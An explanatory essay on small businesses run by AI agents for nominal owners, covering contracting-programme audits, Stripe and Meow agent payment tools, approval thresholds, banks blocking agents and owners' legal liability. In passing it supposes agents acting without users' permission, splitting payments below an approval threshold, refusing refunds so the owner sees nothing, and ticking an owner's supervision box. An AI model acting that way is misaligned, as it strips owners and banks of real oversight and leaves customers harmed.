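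Company documents are similarly weak evidence of control. *SBA's SDVOSB Warning*, a post on the government contracting blog SmallGovCon, advises veterans to spell out their control in company records and minutes. This is sensible for an honest veteran, but an agent could write five years of such minutes in an afternoon. Payroll would be harder for it to arrange. If a shop fills thousands of orders with no employees or contractors, and its owner has a full-time job elsewhere, an examiner would have good reason to ask who is doing the work.

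### What auditors found

For years the government relied on firms to certify themselves as veteran-owned, and auditors found many that did not qualify. GAO's *Service-Disabled Veteran-Owned Small Business Program* (2009) describes 10 firms that had received about $100 million through fraud, abuse of the programme or both. GAO chose the 10 as case studies and did not estimate how common such firms were.

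Different cases required different checks. One owner was not a disabled veteran, so checking his records would have been enough. In another case, a man with a full-time job at MacDill Air Force Base set up a veteran-owned company that won a $900,000 furniture contract. His company passed the contract to his wife's employer, which passed it to a manufacturer that delivered and installed the furniture. Catching that arrangement required asking who was doing the work.

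The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) produced a better estimate two years later. Finn (2011), in a statement for that office, reported that auditors statistically selected 42 businesses and found 32 of them, or 76 percent, ineligible. Those 32 had received $46.5 million in contracts. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 87 percent, assuming simple random sampling. VA OIG's *Audit of the Veteran-Owned and Service-Disabled Veteran-Owned Small Business Programs* (2011) projected that ineligible firms were winning at least 1,400 contracts a year, worth $500 million.

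The 76 percent includes firms that were ineligible for a particular contract as well as firms that did not belong in the programme, and control was only one of the requirements, so it does not measure how many of the veterans were nominees. It is still a high failure rate for a programme whose rules already required veterans to run their own firms.

The VA had begun to check firms more thoroughly by then, but slowly. GAO reported that by April 2012 the VA had not yet applied its stricter process to 3,717 of the 6,178 firms on its list. In the previous four months, 134 of those firms had received $90 million in new contracts. The older, lighter check had often failed to establish who controlled a firm and in effect let businesses certify themselves.

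The problem lasted longer at the Defense Department. SmallGovCon's *DoD SDVOSB Contracts* describes an inspector general's report from early 2020 that concluded the department had awarded $876.8 million to ineligible contractors. The department also had no procedure for tracking whether three contractors had subcontracted too much of their work. On one contract, the project manager worked for the subcontractor.

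These audits are good evidence that self-certification fails when a false answer is worth a lot of money. They are weaker evidence that interviews and document reviews work, because the auditors found firms that broke the rules but did not measure how often a thorough examiner approves a nominee or rejects a veteran who really is in charge.

Examiners sometimes disagree. In one case, the SBA decided that a veteran who owned about 80 percent of a company and held its highest office did not control it, but the agency's appeals office reversed the decision, according to SmallGovCon's *Service-Disabled Veteran “Controlled” SDVOSB With 79% Ownership, Says SBA OHA*. When a competitor challenges a firm's status, the firm has to prove that it qualifies, as the law firm Ward & Berry explains. The process can therefore reach an answer even when the evidence is thin, because a firm that cannot prove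 its case loses.

### Changes in 2024, 2025 and 2026

The SBA has since ended most self-certification. Since the start of 2024, a firm has been able to win a contract reserved for service-disabled veterans only if the SBA has certified it or is still deciding on a complete application it filed before that date. SBA (2025) announced on 11 November 2025 that it had cleared a backlog of more than 2,700 applications. It blamed the backlog on the previous administration, which it said had moved staff to another programme. The announcement does not show how carefully officials examined each file.

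The U.S. Department of Transportation changed its programme's rules on who counts as disadvantaged in an interim rule of 3 October 2025, *Disadvantaged Business Enterprise Program and Disadvantaged Business Enterprise in Airport Concessions Program*. To bring the programme into line with the Constitution, the rule removed the presumption that women and members of certain racial groups are disadvantaged. Every owner must now supply individual evidence of disadvantage, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *DOT Interim Final Rule on DBE Program*. The rule kept the test of control, but officials now have more to read about each applicant.

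The SBA also demanded records from firms already in another programme, 8(a), which serves small businesses with disadvantaged owners. On 5 December 2025 it ordered all 4,300 participants to submit 13 categories of records within 30 days, including three years of financial records, according to SOFX. Kirk, testifying for the SBA's inspector general, said that the office planned to audit in 2026 how the agency certifies these firms. Such an audit could show whether officials who look closely at control usually judge it correctly.

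### From thousands of firms to millions of accounts

An examiner with a recorded interview, payroll records and the right to visit can probably tell whether Ruth runs Tern Hill, unless she has prepared too well. Examining every company this way would be much harder.

None of these agencies' figures shows how much examiner time each application takes, so this estimate assumes ten hours per firm. Clearing the SBA's backlog of 2,700 applications would then take 27,000 hours, or about 15 people working for a year. Checking the 32 million companies that once had to report their owners to FinCEN would take 320 million hours, or almost 180,000 people working for a year. At two hours per firm, checking those companies would still take about 36,000 people a year.

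Competitors also help to police the contracting programmes. A firm that loses a contract to a company falsely claiming veteran status has a reason to complain, and in 2009 such protests were the only government-wide control on the veterans' programme. A bank has no such help, because no competitor loses anything when Tern Hill opens an account. Applicants to the programmes also accept a 90-day review because they want government contracts, whereas Meow advertises that it can set up a company with a working bank account in fifteen minutes.

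A wrongful rejection by a bank would also do more harm than one by the SBA. A veteran whom the SBA rejects can still sell to other customers while she appeals, but a shop that a bank rejects may be unable to take card payments at all.

Banks also have no legal reason to demand what the SBA demands. A veteran who leaves her firm to others breaks the terms of the programme, but any other owner may lawfully hire a manager and take no part in running the business. A bank that copied the veterans' test would turn away many ordinary businesses with absent owners and competent staff, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

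Checking a small share of companies closely would be more realistic. Examining one company in a hundred for ten hours each would take about 1,800 examiners, which is a lot but not unreasonable for the whole American banking industry. The bank would then have to choose which companies to examine, and Tern Hill would be near the bottom of its list.

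## Stripe's agent toolkit and other payment tools for AI agents

A bank that examines few companies closely will learn about Tern Hill mainly from its payments, which the agent makes. An owner who wanted an agent to handle money once had to share her passwords or find a programmer. Payment firms now sell agentic payment tools, which let an AI agent take, request or send payments through a person's or company's account. These tools make it easier for Ruth to be less involved, but they also create records and limits that a shared password does not.

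### How Stripe's toolkit works

Businesses have long been able to connect their own software to Stripe through its application programming interface (API), a set of commands for jobs such as sending an invoice or refunding a customer. The agent toolkit, which Stripe released in November 2024, presents some of these commands to an AI model as tools. At Tern Hill it would work like this:

1. Ruth creates a restricted key in her Stripe account. This is a secret code that permits some actions and blocks others.
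2. She, or a developer, gives the key to the toolkit, which then offers the agent only the tools that the key permits.
3. The agent reads an email from a hotel that wants twelve lampshades and decides to send an invoice. It writes a structured request that names the invoice tool and fills in the customer and the amount. Programmers call this function calling.
4. The toolkit sends the command to Stripe with Ruth's key and returns the result to the agent.

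Stripe now keeps the toolkit in a larger collection of AI software and notes that the toolkit does not cover the whole API. If Ruth's key allows the agent to read her balance but not to issue refunds, the agent cannot issue refunds through the toolkit.

None of these steps includes an identity check, because Ruth already passed the payment firm's checks when she opened the account. The toolkit adds another user to her account without changing the account holder.

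Stripe also runs a server that agents can connect to through an open standard for linking AI models to tools. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a connected agent can create products, prices, coupons, payment links and invoices, start or cancel subscriptions, and update disputes. A few actions carry a "human confirmation" label, including refunds and sending money from Treasury, Stripe's business account. For these, Stripe can require a person to review the request in the account's dashboard, and the request expires if nobody approves it within 24 hours.

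The agent could therefore double the price of every lampshade without triggering Stripe's confirmation, although Ruth could add her own approval rules. Stripe describes the confirmation as a step for agents that connect through a person's login, a connection that somebody must reauthorise at least every 14 days. An owner can instead give an agent its own key, which Stripe recommends for software that needs "independent, persistent access", but the same confirmations may not apply.

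Through the server, an agent can also prepare an application to form a Delaware corporation or limited liability company with Atlas, Stripe's company-formation service. A person still has to pay and to review, sign and submit the documents, so the new company, like Tern Hill, begins with a human name on its papers.

### Cards and wallets for agents

The toolkit began mainly as a way to collect money. In 2026 Stripe added ways for agents to spend it.

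At its annual conference, Stripe (2026) announced that people could let agents pay with Link, its digital wallet for consumers. In Stripe's launch post, *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill explains that the agent never receives the owner's real card number. It gets either a single-use card number or a Shared Payment Token, a credential for sellers whose systems can accept payment directly from software. The owner can limit either one by amount, currency and seller.

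At launch, a person had to approve each request before the agent received anything. Hill wrote that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and "choose when agents can act without additional approval".

It is slightly unclear how far that plan has progressed. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* says customers can approve each purchase, or approve a budget and let the agent "handle the rest". But the Brazilian report *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (Exame, 19 October 2026) found that Link still listed budgets without individual approval as a future function. Later that month, according to BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins*, selected American users could deposit money in advance for purchases by Instinct, an AI shopping service. A deposit limits how much an agent can lose, but it doesn't establish whether a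 person approves each purchase.

Makers of business software are already adopting the wallet. Wix (2026) connected it to Symphony, a group of AI agents for small firms, and said that owners would approve each purchase by WhatsApp or SMS within ten minutes. In its example of a candle shop, however, Symphony reorders the best-selling scent and pays overnight when stock runs low, and the owner wakes up to find the job done. She couldn't have approved the payment within ten minutes unless the message woke her. The example seems to describe what owners want more than how the approval step works.

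Issuing for agents, which lets a business give each agent its own card, may be the more important product for a company like Tern Hill. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* suggests using the cards to buy stock for resale, among other things. Ruth could restrict a card to certain kinds of seller and cap each payment or each month's total. She could loosen the limits later, or remove them for what Stripe calls "trusted agents with broad mandates".

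Each time the agent uses such a card, Stripe can send the charge to Tern Hill's software for approval. The software has two seconds to respond by default, after which the card's standing rules apply. That is too little time for a shop owner to read an invoice, so only a program checks the agent's purchase. Stripe also suggests having agents scan past transactions for unusual purchases, freeze cards and dispute overcharges "without manual oversight". Ruth could have a second agent watch the first, which might catch a duplicate charge but would not involve a human in the decision.

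In October 2026 Stripe extended the idea to its business accounts. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* states that by default the user must review and approve any action that moves real money. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* (2026) reports that within weeks businesses would be able to set spending limits for their agents.

The same report describes an owner who resembles Ruth at her most careful. Vlad Stan is the only employee of Kubrio, a platform on which children make films and games, and he runs it with AI agents. Each morning, an agent called Stash checks the balances, subscriptions, failed payments and refunds and sends him a report, which he reads every day. He plans to let Stash pay contractors and creators, but will still approve every payment. His case shows that an owner can use these tools and remain attentive, though a launch announcement is less likely to feature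 an owner who has stopped reading the reports.

### Business accounts that an agent operates

Meow, the vendor that advises businesses to form a separate company for each agent, claims more for agents in its advertising than Stripe does. Crawford (2026) announced in April, in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, that an agent could apply for an account, complete the KYC steps, issue cards, send wires and create invoices. He wrote that the agent "isn't just assisting, it's actually operating". Some press reports presented this as full autonomy.

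The same announcement contradicts those reports. Crawford wrote that, by default, agents "cannot move money unilaterally". The agent proposes a payment, and no money moves until the owner approves it in a chat or messaging app. Sensitive steps go through a secure link so that the agent never sees the account number. The agent may also fill in the application for the KYC steps, but the person it names must still be real.

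Owners can change the default by switching wires, bank transfers and card spending on or off and setting limits per payment and per day. Crawford also insisted that the owner stays "in the loop" for any movement of funds, so it is unclear how much a customer who turns everything on must still approve. By July, agents could issue cards themselves within controls that the customer sets for each agent, according to Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026). This is convenient for a busy owner, but its safety depends on limits she may have chosen when she had only just started using the product.

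### Signed payment mandates

Approval in an app leaves a record with the firm that runs the app. Google proposed a more portable record, called a mandate, in its Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025. A mandate is a digital statement of what a buyer has authorised. The buyer signs it cryptographically, so a seller or payment firm can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since.

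If Ruth is present for the purchase, she signs the exact basket and price. If she will be away, she can sign conditions in advance, such as forty white shades for no more than $12 each before Friday, and the agent may buy anything that meets them. PYMNTS's *2025* (2025), a review of the year in payments, connects such signed intents with a future in which agents act for users instead of only guiding them through a checkout.

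A mandate would help settle whether Ruth allowed a purchase. The more narrowly she wrote it, the more it reveals about her part in the decision. The order for forty white shades reflects her choices. A mandate to buy "whatever stock the shop needs, up to $3,000 a day" would have an equally valid signature but leave every choice to the agent.

### One payment at Tern Hill

Suppose Ruth has added Tern Hill's bank card to her Link wallet. The agent finds a new supplier, here called Calder Shades, that charges $11 a shade, and it wants forty. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* sets out the procedure, which would run as follows:

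1. The agent looks at Calder's website and sees an ordinary card form, so it needs a one-time card number.
2. It sends Link a spend request for $440, with Calder's name and web address and an explanation of at least 100 characters. In this case it writes: "Forty white drum shades from Calder Shades to restock our best-selling size. Each costs $2 less than at our previous supplier."
3. Link sends Ruth the request. She has 30 minutes to answer, and the agent's explanation is what she reads when deciding. She approves it while waiting for a bus.
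4. Link gives the agent the card number, along with Ruth's name and billing address, and the agent enters them all in Calder's form.
5. Calder adds $25 for delivery. The agent must ask Ruth again, because a higher total needs a new approval.

Every word of the agent's explanation is true. It leaves out that the new shades scorch, which the agent may not know either.

| Who | What they learn from the payment | What they do not learn |
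|---|---|---|
| Ruth | The seller, the price and the agent's reason | That the shades scorch |
| Stripe | The agent's request, its explanation and Ruth's approval | Whether she checked anything before approving |
| Tern Hill's bank | That money left the account, and probably where it went | Who chose the supplier, and why |
| Calder Shades | That somebody paid with a card in Ruth's name | That an agent placed the order, unless the website detects automated visitors |

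Stripe sees the most and still can't tell who decided. The bank, which carried out the owner check, sees a lampshade shop buying lampshades.

If the agent has its own card through Issuing with a limit of $500 per payment, Ruth receives no request for the $440 payment, because it is under the limit. Stripe's records can include a label for the agent and for the order it was filling, but Tern Hill's own software attaches those labels and could attach any others. The bank might see less than before, since it may record only Ruth's transfers to her Stripe balance and not the purchases.

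### Agents inside bank accounts

Many people don't use tools of this kind and instead give the agent their password. On 22 October 2026 the news site Axios reported that large American banks had found AI agents operating in customers' accounts without the banks' approval. Madison Mills, its senior AI reporter, said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given their username and password to an agent the bank had never vetted. Axios had also found evidence of what looked like agents acting without their users' permission, such as by phoning a bank with a complaint.

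The reports were less alarming than some headlines. Mills said that the agents were not hacking or emptying accounts and were largely following their users' instructions. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps* reports that Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, receives a daily count of the agents his firm blocks and called it "not many".

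The banks' difficulty in identifying agents is the more important finding for Tern Hill. A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to distinguish one agent from another, and an agent that a customer has authorised from one that has gone rogue, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank's systems. It has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and its actions leave no separate trail.

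JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Schwab responded by blocking outside agents from logging in or moving money, while Wells Fargo rewrote its terms on who bears the risk. Several banks still let approved services read account data. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that agents acting with a user's permission were "in no way cyberattacks" and that banks should support them, if necessary with read-only access. But he said that letting them move money called for more care.

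Banks also have commercial reasons for caution. National Law Review reports a warning that agents could automatically move household savings from accounts paying about 0.1 percent to alternatives paying 3.3 percent or more, and cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. A bank's decision to block agents is therefore not necessarily evidence of danger, although unlabelled logins with full permissions are still a security problem.

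These reports mostly concern personal accounts, so they can't show how many companies agents run. They do show that some owners will give an agent their password when they lack a better tool. If Stripe's products were banned, Ruth would have to give her agent her password or no access at all, and some owners would choose to share the password.

### Whether the tools widen the gap

"Widening the gap" could mean three different things:

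- **Weaker detection:** the checks reveal less about any given company.
- **More companies affected:** more owners hand their businesses to agents, so the checks miss the decision-maker more often.
- **Slower discovery:** when an agent makes a mistake, people take longer to notice.

#### Weaker detection

The tools have not weakened the identity checks, which never covered how Ruth runs her shop. Before the toolkit, a programmer could already connect an agent to Stripe's older API or write a simple script that refunded every complaint under $20. The toolkit made this kind of automation quicker and opened it to people who can't program.

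The payment firm may learn more than it used to. Stripe has told users that from December 2026 its agent server will reject full-access keys and any restricted key without an "Agent" tag. It also logs the tools that agents call. An owner who looks at her dashboard can then see which keys belong to agents and revoke one without changing her password. Other firms are working on similar labels. Meta, for example, is developing a protocol called Poppy to let companies know when a personal agent is acting for a customer.

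A label identifies the software that sent a command, which is only loosely related to who made the decision. Stripe would log an invoice as an agent's even if Ruth had dictated it word for word, and would log forty payments as hers even if she had typed them in from a list that the agent drew up. The label is also of little use to the bank, which may not receive it.

#### More companies affected

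Here the tools probably do widen the gap. In the earlier invented group of 1,000 applicants, the bank admitted 992 companies, and agents ran 52 of them. Suppose cheaper tools lead another 100 honest owners to hand over their shops to agents. The bank still catches the same number of forgeries and admits the same number of companies, so its check works as well as before. But agents now run 152 of those companies, or about 15 percent instead of 5.

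Purchases by agents through Link rose 38-fold in one month, according to figures that Stripe released on 29 September 2026, but Exame points out that Stripe gave neither the number of purchases nor their value. The total could still be small if it grew from a very small base. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reports that Link powers about 200 agents, and many of these are shopping assistants for consumers. Such assistants buy things for their users but do not run companies.

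Stripe's figures on company owners are, at best, suggestive evidence of passive ownership. Solo founders set up 63 percent of the corporations that Atlas formed in the second quarter of 2026, and The Paypers reports that, according to Stripe, many such businesses rely on agents. The share of solo founders doesn't show how many are as attentive as Stan and how many never log in.

The comparison also depends on what those owners would have done otherwise. An owner who was already sharing her password with an agent had an agent-run business before she signed up for a safer product, so she doesn't add to the number of such businesses. Only owners who would have kept making the decisions themselves, or hired a person to make them, increase that number. Stripe and Meow advertise mainly to people with too much routine work, who surely include both kinds of owner.

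#### Slower discovery

Whether the tools delay the discovery of mistakes depends mostly on how the owner sets her approval step. Suppose Tern Hill has grown and its agent makes 40 payments a day. Ruth requires approval only for payments of $500 or more. On a typical day 36 payments fall below that threshold, and they average $80:

36 × $80 = $2,880 a day that nobody reviews in advance.

This comes to $86,400 over 30 days. If the other four payments average $900, Ruth reviews $3,600 a day. She can truthfully say that she approves more than half of the shop's spending, though she sees only one payment in ten.

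The threshold works well against a single large mistake, such as an attempt to spend $5,000 on chandeliers, which would wait for her approval. It does little about small mistakes that repeat. If one of the 36 payments is $80 a day to a supplier that never delivers, she loses $2,400 in a month without being asked to approve any of it. An agent might also split a $900 purchase into two $450 payments that each fall below the threshold, perhaps only because the supplier sells in boxes of that size.

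If Ruth capped unreviewed payments at $3,000 a day, she could lose no more than that through them in a day, whereas an agent with her bank password could spend everything in the account. But the cap has to leave room for ordinary business, which normally comes to $2,880 a day. It wouldn't stop payments for the missing $80 deliveries, because they would already be part of that total.

Ruth could lower the threshold to zero and approve all 40 payments. At half a minute each, that would take 20 minutes a day, less than most shopkeepers spend on paperwork. The timing would be harder to manage, because requests arrive whenever the agent sends them and expire after half an hour. Anthropic found that users give coding agents more freedom as they become more experienced with them, and Ruth would have the same reasons to raise her threshold after a few months without trouble.

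These tools should help an owner notice problems sooner than sharing a password would, because they come with limits, a separate record and a way to cut off only the agent. But she will probably notice problems later than if she paid the invoices herself, since paying by hand means seeing every supplier's name at least once, even if she is thinking about something else.

### What an approval proves

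Anthropic has built Link into Claude Duet, an application for small businesses. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* concludes that approving each purchase keeps the user, "rather than the agent, as the final decision-maker on every payment". This is right if "final" means that the user can refuse. An approval is decent evidence that somebody with access to Ruth's phone saw a particular request and allowed it. It also shows that she could have intervened in that payment, which her name on the bank's form cannot show.

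The owner's approval doesn't show that she chose the supplier, compared it with others or understood what she was buying. The approval step gives her what Sterz and colleagues, writing about human oversight, call causal power, but her knowledge comes largely from a short explanation by the agent she is supposed to be checking. Extra information may also come from an AI. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* describes a system that pauses an agent before it makes a refund, asks a human to approve, and shows that person an AI model's assessment of the case. The assessment may be useful, but a busy approver could easily adopt it as her own.

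A deceived owner could also produce a perfect set of approvals. If Ruth believed the requests came from Martin Hale in Lisbon, she might read each one carefully and approve it because she trusted his ten years in the lighting trade. The log would show an attentive owner even though she was wrong about who was running her company.

The pattern of approvals is more informative than any single approval. If Ruth approves all forty payments a day, or 1,200 a month, within three seconds each, the log is good evidence that she is not making the decisions. If she refuses some, asks for a different supplier and sometimes takes ten minutes to answer, that suggests she is at least thinking about them. An examiner for the transport programme, which requires owners to analyse what others tell them, could learn a lot from such a log.

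Even a careful approver sees only the decisions that the agent submits to her. Suppose the forty customers with scorched lampshades all ask for refunds. If the agent decides to refund them through Stripe's server, Ruth should receive forty confirmation requests and will quickly realise that something is wrong with the shades. If it refuses, no money moves and she has nothing to approve.

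## Whether liability and transaction monitoring make up for the gap

If Tern Hill's agent refuses all forty refunds, Ruth has nothing to approve, but her customers can still sue the company or dispute the charge with the bank that issued their card. A defender of the present system would point to these remedies first. Identity checks give injured customers and the police a real person with an address, though they were not designed to show who makes the company's decisions. Payment records let an investigator trace the money. Banks also watch for suspicious payments, which look much the same whether Ruth, Daniel or an agent sends them. On this view, asking who makes the decisions would add paperwork and very little safety.

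This defence works only if Ruth's liability for harm gives her good reason to prevent it, and the bank notices the harmful conduct she misses.

### Who answers for decisions they did not make

Tern Hill sold the lampshades, so the customers' main claim is against Tern Hill, no matter who picked the supplier. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, writing for the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, argue that a company's legal duties do not shrink when it delegates work to AI. But Ruth formed Tern Hill as a limited liability company. If the claims come to $100,000 and the company has $20,000 and no insurance, the customers may have to share the $20,000. To reach Ruth's own savings, they would generally have to show that she was personally at fault or had abused the company form. The address on the bank's form helps them find her, but it does not make her personally liable.

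American courts have long dealt with people who hold an office and ignore its duties. The best-known case is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981). Lillian Pritchard was a director of her family's brokerage, which passed money between insurance companies, and after her husband's death she was also its largest shareholder, with 48 percent. Her two sons ran the firm. They took increasing amounts of clients' money and recorded it as "shareholders' loans", which exceeded $12 million by the time the firm went bankrupt in 1975. Although her husband had warned her that one of the sons would take the shirt off his back, Mrs Pritchard visited the office only once and never read the annual accounts.

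The trial court entered judgment for about $10.4 million plus interest against her estate, most of it for her negligence, and the higher courts affirmed. The Supreme Court accepted that a director need not inspect a company's daily work, but said that a director must learn the basics of its business, keep informed and review its financial statements. A director who lacks the knowledge to do this should acquire it or refuse the post, and cannot escape liability by claiming to be a "dummy director".

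In Mrs Pritchard's case, the firm's annual accounts ran to only three or four sheets. The 1975 accounts showed $10.3 million in shareholders' loans and about $550,000 in brokerage income. The court thought that even a cursory reading would have revealed the theft.

If Ruth has not logged in since the spring, she has neglected her company much as Mrs Pritchard neglected hers, but the case would help a lawyer for the customers who were scorched less than it appears to. The court noted that a director's duty normally does not extend to outsiders, but it treated Mrs Pritchard rather like the director of a bank because the brokerage held its clients' money in trust. Tern Hill's customers buy lampshades from it rather than entrusting it with their savings. Ruth is also the sole owner, so there are no other shareholders to complain about her neglect. Delaware lets the owners of a limited liability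 company restrict its managers' duties by agreement, so a New Jersey decision about corporate directors would offer only loose guidance.

The customers would also have to prove that a careful director would have prevented the loss. The New Jersey court discussed *Barnes v. Andrews*, a 1924 case in which Judge Learned Hand excused a figurehead director because nobody could show that more diligence from him would have saved a badly managed company. Mrs Pritchard's sons were stealing so openly that a firm objection, or the threat of a lawsuit, would probably have stopped them. Tern Hill's accounts would show only that it was paying less for its shades and that returns had risen by 3 percent, so a director who read them might not have seen the danger without also reading the complaints, which would have revealed it.

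Directors can often defend themselves by showing that they relied on reports in good faith. The New Jersey statute protected directors who relied on an independent accountant's reports, or on company reports that certain officers had vouched for. An agent's weekly summary is hard to fit into either group, especially if Ruth is the only officer. Even a report that did qualify would not protect her if it plainly showed the problem, as Mrs Pritchard's accounts did.

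*Francis* may also be an imperfect guide to American law in general. In *The Story of Francis v. United Jersey Bank*, Kesten and Kraakman (2025) note that most students of corporate law know the case as the classic illustration of a director's duty of oversight, but in their subtitle they describe it as a good story making bad law.

English courts have treated inactive directors similarly. *Re Westmid Packing Services* (1998) concerned whether to ban the directors of an insolvent company from serving as directors. Two of them had let a third dominate the board. The Court of Appeal held that directors may delegate, and often need to, but may not give up responsibility altogether. It accepted that the third man might have deceived the other two, but still found that they had breached their duties by letting it happen. A ban is useful here because, unlike a claim for money, it does not depend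 on how much the company has left.

### Fault in passive and deceived owners

A passive owner knows that she has handed the business to an agent, so a court can reasonably ask what she did to supervise it. If the owner was deceived, the court has to ask whether a careful person in her position would have discovered the truth. Ruth was probably careless if she trusted Martin Hale after one friendly message, but she may not have been if he forged references that would have fooled an experienced retailer. *Westmid* suggests that deception alone would not excuse her if she had stopped supervising the company.

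Negligence may be enough for a civil claim, but offences such as money laundering usually require knowledge. The law can treat people as if they knew when they deliberately avoided finding out, which is called wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court defined it in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, text on FindLaw). A Hong Kong manufacturer bought a French company's deep fryer, made for a foreign market and so without American patent markings, and copied it. The manufacturer then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied the design.

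The Court set two requirements:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The Supreme Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, which means failing to know of a risk one should have known about. The lower court had required only that the manufacturer be deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too loose, but upheld the verdict because the evidence also showed wilful blindness.

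Under this test, an owner who merely stops logging in is not wilfully blind. Ruth probably is wilfully blind if she strongly suspects that the agent is inventing reviews and tells it to leave reviews out of its reports. She probably is, too, if she has become nearly sure that Martin is a fraud and invents excuses to avoid a video call. The table gives the likely result in each case, though a court would need many more facts.

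| Owner | Careless? | Wilfully blind? |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, reads the complaints every Friday | Probably not | No |
| Passive, has not logged in since the spring | Probably | No, unless she suspected something and avoided the evidence |
| Deceived by a convincing Martin | Depends on what a careful person would have checked | No |
| Nearly sure that Martin is a fraud and avoids finding out | Yes | Probably |

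The law can therefore treat passive and deceived owners differently, but it does so afterwards, using evidence of what they knew. Many of the worst mistakes at an agent-run shop would fall in the second row, where a negligence claim is plausible, a criminal charge is unlikely and the company may have little money.

### What the banks now make customers accept

Banks take the simpler approach of making the customer responsible whether or not she was at fault. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), effective 21 May, covers both business and personal accounts. It makes a customer solely responsible for supervising anyone she authorises to use an account, and for their transactions, including those she "did not want or intend". But it defines these representatives as people, so it does not clearly cover AI agents.

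The next version of the bank's agreement, effective 24 November, addresses agents. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), Wells Fargo tells customers that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank also reserves the right to block such tools. According to National Law Review, the new section says customers use agents at their own risk and disclaims any duty to monitor the agents.

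According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the terms, the customer remains responsible even when the agent exceeds its instructions. She must withdraw the agent's permission in time and keep proof that she did so, and she remains liable until the bank has been told. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove that she had told an agent to stop but it carried on. Ruth would face that question if she told her agent to stop paying Calder Shades but left its access in place.

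Other banks have adopted similar terms since the October reports of agents in customers' accounts. From 1 January 2027, JPMorgan Chase will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own, National Law Review reports. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that a Citibank spokesperson confirmed that customers who give outside agents access are responsible for what happens through them. Bank of America has also changed its terms, according to TechRadar. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises any money leaving an account, IBTimes UK reports.

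Bank terms do not automatically override federal consumer protection law, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). But the federal protections for unauthorised electronic transfers mainly cover accounts held for personal, family or household purposes, so they usually would not cover Tern Hill. A deceived owner may also have little protection. Wells Fargo's terms of May 2025 did not count a transfer as unauthorised merely because somebody had tricked the customer into making it, according to La Nación's *Wells Fargo hace un movimiento importante para enviar dinero desde EE.UU* (2025).

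These terms strengthen the accountability defence, since Ruth cannot easily blame the agent and ask the bank for her money back. They do much less for the customers with scorched lampshades, because they only divide losses between Ruth's company and its bank. They may even give the bank less reason to find out who is deciding, because if the agent's instructions count as Ruth's, the bank can protect itself without recording whether she or the agent sent them.

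### Whether the threat of liability changes what owners do

Ruth's liability might still protect customers if it made her supervise the agent. She would do so only if she expected a loss and could make it less likely. The first condition can easily fail, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose that reading the complaints and checking the suppliers takes Ruth two hours a week. If she values her time at $30 an hour, supervision costs her $3,120 a year. Without it, there is a 5 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost her $100,000. With it, the chance falls to 1 percent. Supervision is then worth the effort if:

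(chance without supervision − chance with supervision) × loss > cost of supervision

With the true figures, the left side is 4 percent of $100,000, or $4,000, more than $3,120. But Ruth can only act on what she believes. Suppose that after eight quiet months she thinks the chances are ten times smaller.

| What Ruth faces | Yearly cost if she does not supervise | Yearly cost if she does |
|---|---|---|
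| The true risk, with a $100,000 loss | $5,000 | $1,000 + $3,120 = $4,120 |
| The risk as she sees it, with a $100,000 loss | $500 | $100 + $3,120 = $3,220 |
| The true risk, but she can lose only $20,000 | $1,000 | $200 + $3,120 = $3,320 |

In the second row, a rational Ruth stops reading the complaints. A court would have to set the penalty above $780,000 to make supervision seem worthwhile to her. If she sees no risk at all, no penalty is large enough, because she multiplies it by a probability of zero. A deceived owner is often in this position, because it has not occurred to her that Martin might be an AI agent.

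The third row shows that limited liability weakens the incentive even for an owner who fully understands the risk, because she can lose only what is in the company and the customers bear any further losses.

The second condition, being able to reduce the risk, is easier for a passive owner to meet. Ruth can set limits, forbid certain suppliers or disconnect the agent. A deceived owner who discovers the truth can do some of this too, but until then, threatening her with punishment does not deter whoever is making the decisions. A criminal playing Martin may be glad that Ruth would take the blame. Knobel pointed out that if no human is behind Martin, the threat of prison deters nobody.

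Defenders of liability can reasonably reply that owners do not have to estimate the risk alone. An insurer with enough claims data could charge Ruth $5,500 a year if nobody reviewed the complaints and $1,200 if she reviewed them every week. The $4,300 saving is more than the cost of her supervision, so she would read the complaints even if she thought it a waste of time. Insurance would also give injured customers more than the $20,000 in Tern Hill's account.

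This reply depends on Ruth buying insurance. An owner who sees no risk may not bother unless a landlord, marketplace or payment firm requires it. The insurer would also need claims data on businesses run by agents, which are new. And it would need some way to confirm that Ruth reads the complaints herself, since an agent could tick the box for her.

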